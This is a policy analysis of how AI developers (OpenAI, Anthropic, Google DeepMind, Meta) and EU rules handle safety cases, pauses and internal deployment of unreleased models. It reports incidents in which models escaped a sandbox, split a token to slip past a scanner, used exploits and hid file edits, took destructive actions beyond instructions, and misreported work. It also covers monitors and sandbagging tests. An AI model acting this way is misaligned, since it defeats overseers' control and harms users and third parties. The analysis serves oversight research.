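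CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* emphasises that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. In September, staff lost time partly because the automatic stop had failed and partly because they were unsure whether the run should stop. Control Room addresses the failure of the automatic stop. It reduces the delay caused by uncertainty only if OpenAI lets monitors order a stop themselves, which the system allows, and accepts that they will sometimes interrupt harmless work. CIOL notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

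On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) placed these controls within a sequence of three stages. A model starts in research, where staff train and test it in sandboxes. It may then move to internal deployment and then to external deployment, and it needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about the model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment and the controls built into products.

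The reviews suit the way evidence accumulates. Staff need to prove only that a half-trained model is safe in its sandbox, not that it would be safe in the hands of millions of users. But an argument that depends on the sandbox doesn't show much about the model's safety outside it, so staff need new evidence each time the model moves to a new setting. For example, OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra unfit for release but still considered its base model suitable for further training.

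### When an approved case fails

Requiring the safety case before the training run removes the interval between crossing a threshold and completing the case. If a case takes 40 days to write and review, the run starts 40 days later. The company still loses that time, but no stronger model exists during the wait.

If the approved case turns out to be wrong, a second interval runs from the first credible sign of failure to the approval of a corrected case. Suppose that senior leaders approve a run on 1 March. On 20 March, testers find a way out of the sandbox, and staff stop the run that day. They finish the repairs on 30 March, and the leaders approve a new case on 5 April. The second interval lasts 16 days and starts after the model has already had 19 days of training. The model's weights exist, staff may want to use it to test the repair, and the company will lose money it has already spent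 if it rolls the model back.

A safety case may also fail long before the first sign that it has. For example, a case that assumed OpenAI's agents worked separately would have been wrong for months before staff learned of the agents' message board, and its failure would not have triggered a pause during that time.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), by a doctoral student in safety assurance, describes a common source of such errors. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for and specify the conditions in which it will operate. If they draw the boundary too narrowly, they never address some of the risks. A safety case for the September run might have been accurate about the sandbox and still have missed the escape if it left out a network service the model could reach. Long argues more generally that applying established safety methods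 to advanced AI quickly raises unsolved scientific problems.

One error can also invalidate several safety cases. If ten runs use the same type of sandbox, a flaw in it undermines the containment argument for all ten, even if only one model has found it. Control Room could help, because staff can use its links between jobs and cases to see which jobs depend on a faulty argument. The published descriptions cover how it stops jobs by their individual numbers, but not whether withdrawing a safety case stops every job linked to it. If it doesn't, staff would have to find and stop the other nine runs themselves.

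If a worrying result can stop an expensive run, the team has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to produce one. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) similarly expects rules that tie deployment to safety cases to discourage companies from giving models tasks in which they might behave badly, such as cyber evaluations. OpenAI's guidelines partly counter this by making stress tests and repeated attacks part of the safety case, so a team that skips them should fail to get approval.

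### OpenAI judges its own cases

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour. In September, it was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. An "approved safety case" in Control Room may therefore be much weaker than the term suggests. thezvi thought the list was good and that carrying it all out would be a large improvement, but doubted that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

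Westover's main criticism is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to continue, and dangerous work might proceed with a "stamp of approval". He was writing about a scheme in which outside auditors could halt development if a company failed to convince them before deployment. OpenAI's rule avoids part of his objection because it applies during training, well before release. The rest applies more strongly to OpenAI's rule, because the people who approve the case are the ones under pressure to continue.

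The Preparedness Framework's reviewers don't fill this gap. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI did not commit to such a review, and neither body is independent of the company.

David Robinson, who led safety transparency work at OpenAI before leaving, criticises the company's habit of fixing problems only after they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He wants AI companies to learn from safety experts in fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. The new rule partly addresses his criticism, because staff are asked to imagine failures before a run starts. But OpenAI took the models offline and announced Control Room only after an escape and a failed stop had shown that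 these measures were needed.

Outside checks began in November, when OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, as a complement to its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

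A training safety case ought to answer these questions. OpenAI may not demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask for confidential evidence to be removed. thezvi welcomes the project but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors complement the internal cases and have no stated veto over a run. During Apollo's four months, OpenAI can approve many more runs.

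No government body was ready to take over the decision either. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging during development itself, but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. OpenAI had conceded in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and had called for binding national regulation, in its policy chief's post *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

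By 1 December, OpenAI had also proposed a common standard under which every company would show that its safeguards were sufficient whenever its models were about to exceed a set capability limit. InfoCom reports that the first such test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits but suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss much of the progress made in the runs that the September guidelines cover.

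## Company use of unreleased models: OpenAI's long-horizon model and Claude Mythos Preview

Internal deployment is the option developers most often keep available between crossing a capability threshold and completing a safety case. OpenAI let staff use versions of Astra while the public release was on hold, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview throughout the company while limiting outside access to chosen partners. OpenAI's September guidelines cover how the company trains a model, but not how employees then use it.

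One reason developers keep using unreleased models internally is that these models now do much of the research. Anthropic wrote in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks it does on its own. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August staff were also relying on Model 2, an apparently stronger model that the company had no plans to release. Suspending internal use would slow the research behind a developer's next model, whereas postponing a release loses sales.

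Internal use also produces evidence for a safety case. In the same update, Anthropic asks whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and whether it would succeed. Anthropic based its answer to the first question partly on pilot use inside the company.

Outsiders can see little of this use, and the model they can examine may differ from the one staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal models differ from released ones in configuration, access and purpose. Delaney and colleagues count a released model as internal use when staff run it with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. A safety case for the public version may not cover that configuration.

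### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company stopped and later resumed internal use of an unreleased model. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry, a result OpenAI announced in May. Employees had limited access to the model, and OpenAI monitored what it did.

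The model caused trouble because it often looked for a way around restrictions, where earlier models usually gave up. In one internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit work publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the method while another company was testing Opus on the contest.

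In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. Many safety controls check one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable by itself.

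After incidents like these, OpenAI stopped internal access to the model, but did not describe this as required by its Preparedness Framework. Staff turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. They also built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions, can pause a session and alerts the user. Users can now inspect the model's work more easily. The user, who knows the task best but also wants it finished, decides whether an alert was a false alarm.

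OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and the company judged every missed action to be of low severity. It published no counts, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each rerun. The test is good evidence of improvement on known failures, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

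Some of the missed actions were low in severity only because they failed. In one, the model tried, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' machines, but couldn't get in. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In a third, it needlessly started a second coding agent with a setting that turns off approval checks. A model with wider permissions could do much more damage with the same behaviour.

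OpenAI restored limited access after the test. By 20 July, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Outsiders learned of the suspension only after it was over, and they can't tell how long it lasted because OpenAI didn't give dates for the stop or the return.

The next day, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. By the time of the attack, OpenAI had probably built its monitor for the long-horizon model, but it was not yet monitoring every evaluation.

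Months before the attack, two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to New York Times reporting in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously but recognised that it had to move faster on security. The emails cast doubt on whether OpenAI's July account is typical of how it handled unreleased models.

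### One day of review for Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let employees use a new version of a model as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Staff could then use it in coding tools that let it take many actions without asking for approval. Mythos Preview showed such a large jump in ability during training that the company added a 24-hour review, described in its *System Card* (2026) for the model. During the review, only a small testing group had access, and other staff could not use the model in tools that let it act on company systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this review an important and overlooked detail.

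During the 24 hours, alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. An automated auditor probed the model in simulated scenarios, including a variant in which researchers had suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Staff replayed a week of real coding requests from employees and checked whether the model was sandbagging. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team combined the results into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before lifting the restriction. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

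The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and the model refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic had signs before widespread use that the model could be harder to supervise than its predecessor.

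Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour only in later internal use, when it recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to end a particular evaluation, it took down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version published an employee's internal code on a public web page. In one case, the model used an exploit to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions internally, but believed the risk had ultimately been manageable.

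This is partly because the automated auditor cannot easily simulate the very long sessions in which such behaviour tends to appear. Because access was restricted to a small group, the model also did less varied work than it would across the company, and the short deadline encouraged staff to look for the most blatant failures.

The behaviour was also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. If these behaviours occurred independently at exactly those fixed rates, staff would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt to get around a restriction, and about 1.5 million for the same chance of seeing clear dishonesty (roughly three divided by the rate in each case). Tests that deliberately tempt the model can find such behaviour with fewer responses,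 but only if the testers have thought of the right temptation.

A comparison with the previous model would not have revealed the problem either. Tests of the model's choices suggested that every version of Mythos Preview was less inclined to misbehave than Claude Opus 4.6. The added risk came from Mythos Preview's greater ability, which made rare bad choices more damaging and led staff to give it new kinds of work. Reviewers who check only whether a model behaves better than the last one can therefore approve a more dangerous model.

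Anthropic published its full argument about these risks on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Until then, its latest Risk Report had covered nothing more capable than Opus 4.6. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

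### Should the safety case come first?

The argument for completing a safety case before internal deployment starts with harm to outsiders. Transformer reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a nonprofit that develops AI standards, compared the danger to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board. Stopping a model after an incident doesn't always undo the harm. For example, OpenAI could close the NanoGPT submission, but the other entrants would still know the method.

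Internal use can also weaken the safety case. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* defines "privileged tasks" as those that materially shape a developer's research or infrastructure, including generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research. If a model helps with these tasks before its developer has assessed it, some of the evidence for its safety may depend on its own work. This has already happened to a limited extent. Anthropic used Mythos Preview as an investigator and judge in an audit of the model's own behaviour because it was much better than earlier models at drawing out worrying actions. Anthropic also ran the audit with Opus 4.6 in these roles and found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. It could make this comparison because it still had an older model that could do the job reasonably well.

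The reply is that a developer can't write a convincing safety case without some real use of the model. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and the incidents at both companies support this. A developer that had to finish the case first would rely on the kind of evidence that failed to reveal Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. Both companies benefit from this conclusion because it lets them use their best models sooner, but they supported it by publishing their own embarrassing failures.

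However, the need for evidence justifies only as much use as is needed to get it. After its 24-hour review, Anthropic could have continued with a small group for weeks and kept the model away from training data and safety research during that time. It has since begun preparing more tests that run inside the tools its employees use, which should reveal some failures before anyone relies on the model.

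A small trial can miss rare behaviours. Suppose 50 employees each get 200 responses a day from a model, for a daily total of 10,000. They would probably see a behaviour with a rate of 0.01% within three days, but would need 150 days for the same chance of seeing one with a rate of 0.0002%. A developer won't wait that long for every version. Since it can't show that no rare failure will occur, it has to argue that one would do limited damage.

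A developer could meet both arguments by completing a narrow safety case before a trial. The case would show that the developer can detect misbehaviour, stop it and repair the damage. It would not yet have to show that the model will behave well, which the trial is meant to help establish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes proposals for safety cases which argue that the chance of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable level during a set deployment window. A trial could have a window of a few weeks, after which access would end unless the developer had completed a broader case.

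### Telling a trial from routine dependence

For this approach to work, a developer has to distinguish a trial from ordinary use, and the usual definitions don't do this. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses "internal deployment" for any case where a provider makes a model available for use within its own organisation, so the term covers both a few researchers with a sandbox and thousands of employees with a coding agent. In November, OpenAI separated research from internal deployment but put all practical work by employees into a single stage.

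A more useful way to distinguish internal uses is by what the company does with the model's output, what the model can access, and what would happen if the company suddenly had to stop using it.

| | Testing | Supervised trial | Routine dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out what the model can and will do | Find out how it behaves in real work | Get the work done |
| Access | Isolated systems with no real data or live services | Named users and reversible tasks, with no privileged tasks | Company code, data and infrastructure |
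| Supervision | Testers watch for escapes and study the results | A live monitor can stop the model, and people check its output before using it | Automated monitoring, with people checking only part of the output |
| Safety case needed first | The model can't get out | Staff can catch a failure and repair the damage | The risk is acceptable even with little human oversight |
| Effect of ending access | A test finishes late | The company learns less | Other projects slow down or stop |

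Anthropic makes the same distinction about supervision in its *Alignment Risk Update*. It considers serious harm very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing their output. It expects more risk if models routinely carry out significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do.

By these criteria, OpenAI's limited use of the long-horizon model was close to a supervised trial, since the company could withdraw access and did. But its first safeguards were too weak for a supervised trial, because they could miss a harmful sequence of individually acceptable actions. In the NanoGPT incident, what was called an evaluation was not testing in the table's sense, because the model had a route to the public internet, even if OpenAI didn't know about it.

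Anthropic went from testing Mythos Preview to relying on it more or less routinely, with almost no trial period in between. It monitored internal use, but staff soon used the model in research, training and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement. Model 2 was also in heavy use when Anthropic assessed it in August. Axios reports that the company was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests could no longer measure further gains in ability.

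A trial can also become routine gradually, as more people join and the model gets more permissions. According to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI's employees can connect internally deployed models to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Each connection may be reasonable for its task, but together they can invalidate the argument that the company could repair any damage. A developer could prevent this by fixing the number of users, the permitted tasks and an end date in advance, and requiring new approval to change any of them.

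These limits matter even more for a model that will never be released. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A developer that has to complete a safety case only before external deployment could depend on such a model for years without completing one.

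## Google DeepMind's response plans and Meta's development stop

Google DeepMind and Meta both revised their frameworks in April 2026. Google DeepMind may continue training a model that has crossed a capability threshold under its framework if it considers the weights secure enough. Meta may continue developing a model at the highest risk level in its framework only if safeguards have reduced the risk.

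### From alert to response plan

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has five capability thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. Three concern misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other two concern AI research. A model crosses the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reported that version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September.

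Version 3.1 also introduced two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and a model reaches the other when it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each of the five main thresholds. This safety buffer is meant to catch a model that might cross the main threshold before the next full assessment. Google doesn't publish the size of the buffer.

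When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind staff assess how close it is to the main threshold, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans will involve better security for the model's weights and deployment safeguards such as safety training and monitoring. If staff find that the model is still far from the main threshold and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. Anthropic needed a board vote to make a similar correction under its 2023 policy, but Google doesn't specify who must approve one.

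The framework sets no deadline for the response plan, and training can continue while staff write it. The framework is also inconsistent about which model the plan covers. The main text applies the plan to the model that set off the alert, while the glossary describes it as preparation for "future models".

Google may also learn late that a model has reached an alert threshold. It commits to a full assessment only before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and it checks later versions for large gains after post-training. It can test earlier "as appropriate", but employees could be using a model for months before Google has to assess it.

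### What may go ahead before approval

If the model has crossed one of the main thresholds, staff build safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. They support this estimate with a safety case, which the "appropriate governance function" reviews. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) required approval only before general availability, but version 3.1 requires it before any external deployment.

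Training may continue before approval, because Google explicitly exempts further development from the requirement for deployment safeguards. The remaining condition is security, for which Google recommends "Security Level 2+" at the misuse thresholds. That level is designed to stop insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google recommends level 3 on RAND's scale for the acceleration threshold and level 4 for full automation.

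Google can also decide that weaker security is adequate, for example because similar models have the same level of protection. If the security isn't adequate, the model fails the test for further development, but the framework contains no instruction to stop training.

Large-scale internal deployment may also go ahead before approval if the model has crossed only a misuse threshold. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. If the model has crossed an AI research threshold, Google must approve a safety case before any "high-risk" internal deployment, such as automating AI research or building the company's security infrastructure.

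In version 3.0, the safety case requirement applied to large-scale internal rollouts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In version 3.1, it depends on what employees use the model for rather than how many use it, though the framework's change log doesn't mention this change. Five researchers automating AI experiments would therefore need an approved safety case, while thousands of employees could use the same model to summarise documents without one. The type of use is a better guide to the danger than the number of users, but Google has to classify every use correctly, and a general coding assistant could move from harmless work to AI research within an afternoon.

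A limited external release needs approval but not always a full capability assessment. For a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, Google may skip the assessment if reviewers find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had crossed a threshold. Assuming a crossing in this way is a form of precautionary treatment. If the model has in fact crossed a main threshold, the reviewers also need a safety case.

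Google used both internal deployment and limited release for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's engineers were already using the model for daily work, including designing algorithms, while only trusted cybersecurity partners had outside access. The review of the model's documentation in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that Google could not rule out that the model had crossed various capability thresholds.

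Google planned to give these partners and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. As with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the safety case for such a version would depend on how Google chooses and supervises the users, not on the model refusing requests. For a general release, Google would need a new argument based on the guardrails.

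### Who approves Google's safety cases

Google doesn't say who makes up its "appropriate governance function". The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate concerns. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement overall, but calls this section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

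The reviewers may also conclude that Google's release adds little risk if another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires the company to acknowledge publicly when it lowers its requirements because of a competitor, but Google's has no such rule.

In August, Google was preparing to move 90 specialists who assess its models' risks from DeepMind to its lobbying and public policy division, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian article citing Quartz. Some of the specialists worried about losing their independence and access to the developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said it would keep its access to DeepMind and its computing resources. The move could affect the evidence given to whoever approves safety cases, though it doesn't show who that is.

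### Meta's high and critical levels

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes threat scenarios that could lead to them, such as a small, low-skilled group learning to make a biological weapon. Meta rates a model by how much it could contribute to a scenario before any safeguards are in place.

Meta rates a model High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta may then continue developing the model but must tighten access to the weights. It may deploy the model only with safeguards that it has defined, implemented and validated, and that reduce the risk to the level of a "moderate or lower" model.

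A model is Critical if continued development could itself substantially contribute to a scenario, for example because the model might carry out an attack during training. It is also Critical if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk under its deployment plans. This includes new kinds of catastrophic risk that Meta doesn't know how to measure or limit.

The second route makes the rating depend partly on the safeguards and the release plan, although Meta describes its ratings as pre-mitigation. A model could be Critical if Meta planned to publish the weights, but only High if Meta planned to keep it on its own servers behind effective filters. Meta could therefore lift the restriction on development by changing the release plan, without changing the model.

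### What happened to the development stop

In the 2025 version of its framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model was Critical and the company couldn't mitigate the risk. The 2026 version replaces this with "Develop with Mitigations". Meta will continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This still amounts to a stop when the safeguards aren't ready, but a summary table in the framework sets a vaguer condition, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels".

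The rule for releasing a High model changed less. Meta already promised in 2025 to hold such a model back until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate levels, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. However, Meta has widened the Critical level, which in 2025 covered only models that would uniquely enable a scenario, to include models whose continued development is itself dangerous.

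In 2025, Meta said that only "a small number of experts" would keep access to a Critical model, according to Tom's Guide. The 2026 version has no such limit. The Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, or both oversee "heightened access controls" and can decide who needs access.

Meta promises to protect a Critical model's weights from theft and tampering only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such qualification to its security promise for High models, which are less dangerous.

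The qualification concerns security and doesn't directly permit Meta to continue development. But Meta also argues that a Critical model needs access limits too strict for active development, because developers need wider access. If Meta decides that those limits aren't commercially practicable, it loses one of its reasons for stopping, though it would still have to show that safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

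In October, Meta applied the rules for High models to Muse Wonder. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out the High level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. The model was already available to developers when Meta wrote that its full safety report would follow "soon". The framework allows Meta to release a model before the report, since it only requires publication "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment".

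"Moderate or lower" may also permit more failures than the phrase suggests. In Meta's example criteria for biological misuse, a model must respond safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests in a standard test, and to 40% when testers use typical methods of attack. A model could therefore fail on 60% of the requests that use these methods and still meet this part of the criteria. Meta says it may demand more of riskier models, and it also requires strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack.

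### One model under both frameworks

Suppose a model halfway through training is given ten attempts at each simple hacking challenge in one category, and solves 80% of the challenges at least once. Suppose also that this score reaches Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Meta's trigger is a score of 75%, which a model would be expected to reach with only a 13% chance of success on every attempt, if the attempts were independent.

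| | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| That day | Start assessing how close the model is to the cyber threshold and prepare a response plan. Training may continue. | Rate the model provisionally High, block the deployment under assessment and move on to harder tests. Training may continue unless the model is Critical. |
| Before internal use | No safety case for the cyber threshold. If the model has also crossed an AI research threshold, an approved safety case before high-risk use. | Complete the harder tests. If the model is High for internal use, validate safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
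| Before release | If the model has crossed the threshold, an approved safety case, even for a small group of outsiders. | If the model is High, validated safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and approval by the responsible executive. |

Meta's framework is ambiguous about internal use of High models. It counts internal use as deployment, so its general rule for High models should apply. But in the section on chemical and biological risks, Meta's promise not to deploy a High model without strong evidence for its safeguards covers only external deployment. A Meta team could therefore cite the framework to justify using a High model internally.

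If the harder tests show that the model can find and exploit a critical flaw in popular software, Meta rates it High but can continue development. If testers also conclude that the model might attack outside systems during training, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Meta rates it Critical. Meta must then stop development until it has validated the safeguards.

Google may continue training in both cases if it considers the security adequate. If the model had crossed the cyber threshold, Google would have to approve a safety case before any external release. Staff might add monitoring or isolate the model because of a possible attack during training, but the framework wouldn't require them to stop training.

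### The 2025 ratings

In December 2025, before these revisions, six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For every score, they give their reasoning, the relevant quotations and suggestions for improvement, so readers can check it.

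Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. A company at the median could therefore triple its score by copying practices that its peers had already adopted.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
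| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Governance | 75% | 20% |

The study treats a commitment to pause as part of analysing and evaluating risks. Under its criteria, a company should set measurable levels of risk and matching standards for its safeguards, and promise to pause development or deployment if it can't meet those standards. The scores for this area combine pause commitments with other criteria, such as defining how much risk is acceptable, on which every company scored below 25%.

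The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who would make the final decision or who could veto it. The researchers also criticised companies for promising to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. Google's 2026 framework still allows staff to choose specific safeguards after a model has crossed a threshold.

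The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that AI companies have had far less time to develop their practices than the aviation or nuclear industries, and that grading involves subjective judgement. The scores also apply to older texts. According to METR, the frameworks available that month included Google's version 3.0 and Meta's original Frontier AI Framework. Both companies have since replaced them.

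The study also checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Meta's 2025 promise to stop development was clear, but it applied only if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk. Such a commitment could earn credit even if its conditions were so narrow that the company would hardly ever have to stop.

The text of a framework also can't show what a company will do. OpenAI had a halt clause in 2026 but continued some of Astra's development, while Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment but still postponed pretraining its next model. A high score would not have predicted either decision. But specific wording makes it easier to judge a company's conduct afterwards. If Meta let a hundred employees work with a Critical model, outsiders could argue that it had broken its 2025 promise to limit access to a small number of experts. Under the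 2026 version, they could not cite a limit on the number of people with access.

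## The European Union's code of practice and its interim report

Meta could soften its promises because it had written them itself, but the European Union's AI Act makes some similar promises law. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

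Article 55 does not specify how a developer should do this, but a code of practice supplies the detail. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published it on 10 July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) contains the rules that matter after a developer crosses a capability threshold and before it completes a safety case.

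OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does. Even for a developer that has signed, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### A compute trigger and capability tiers

The Act identifies models with systemic risk mainly by the computing power used to train them, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. As adopted in 2024, Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that an early draft of the code would have required notice two weeks before training started. The final chapter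 contains no such rule.

Computing power is easy to measure and predict, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. A cluster performing 10^20 useful calculations a second would pass the limit in about 28 hours. The Decoder noted that GPT-4, released in 2023, was already thought to have passed it. The Commission therefore learns from the notification that a large model is coming, possibly months before anyone can know whether the model could help to build a weapon.

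Under the code, developers also define risk tiers, which work like the capability thresholds in company frameworks. Each tier must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though a developer may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. In its framework, the developer must outline the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer can use this estimate to judge roughly when it will need its next safety case.

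OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the company's framework under the code. It has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the description of the highest closely follows the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical. A model can move from the second tier to the third through reinforcement learning without a new notification under Article 52, because its developer has already reported the model.

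### When a developer may proceed

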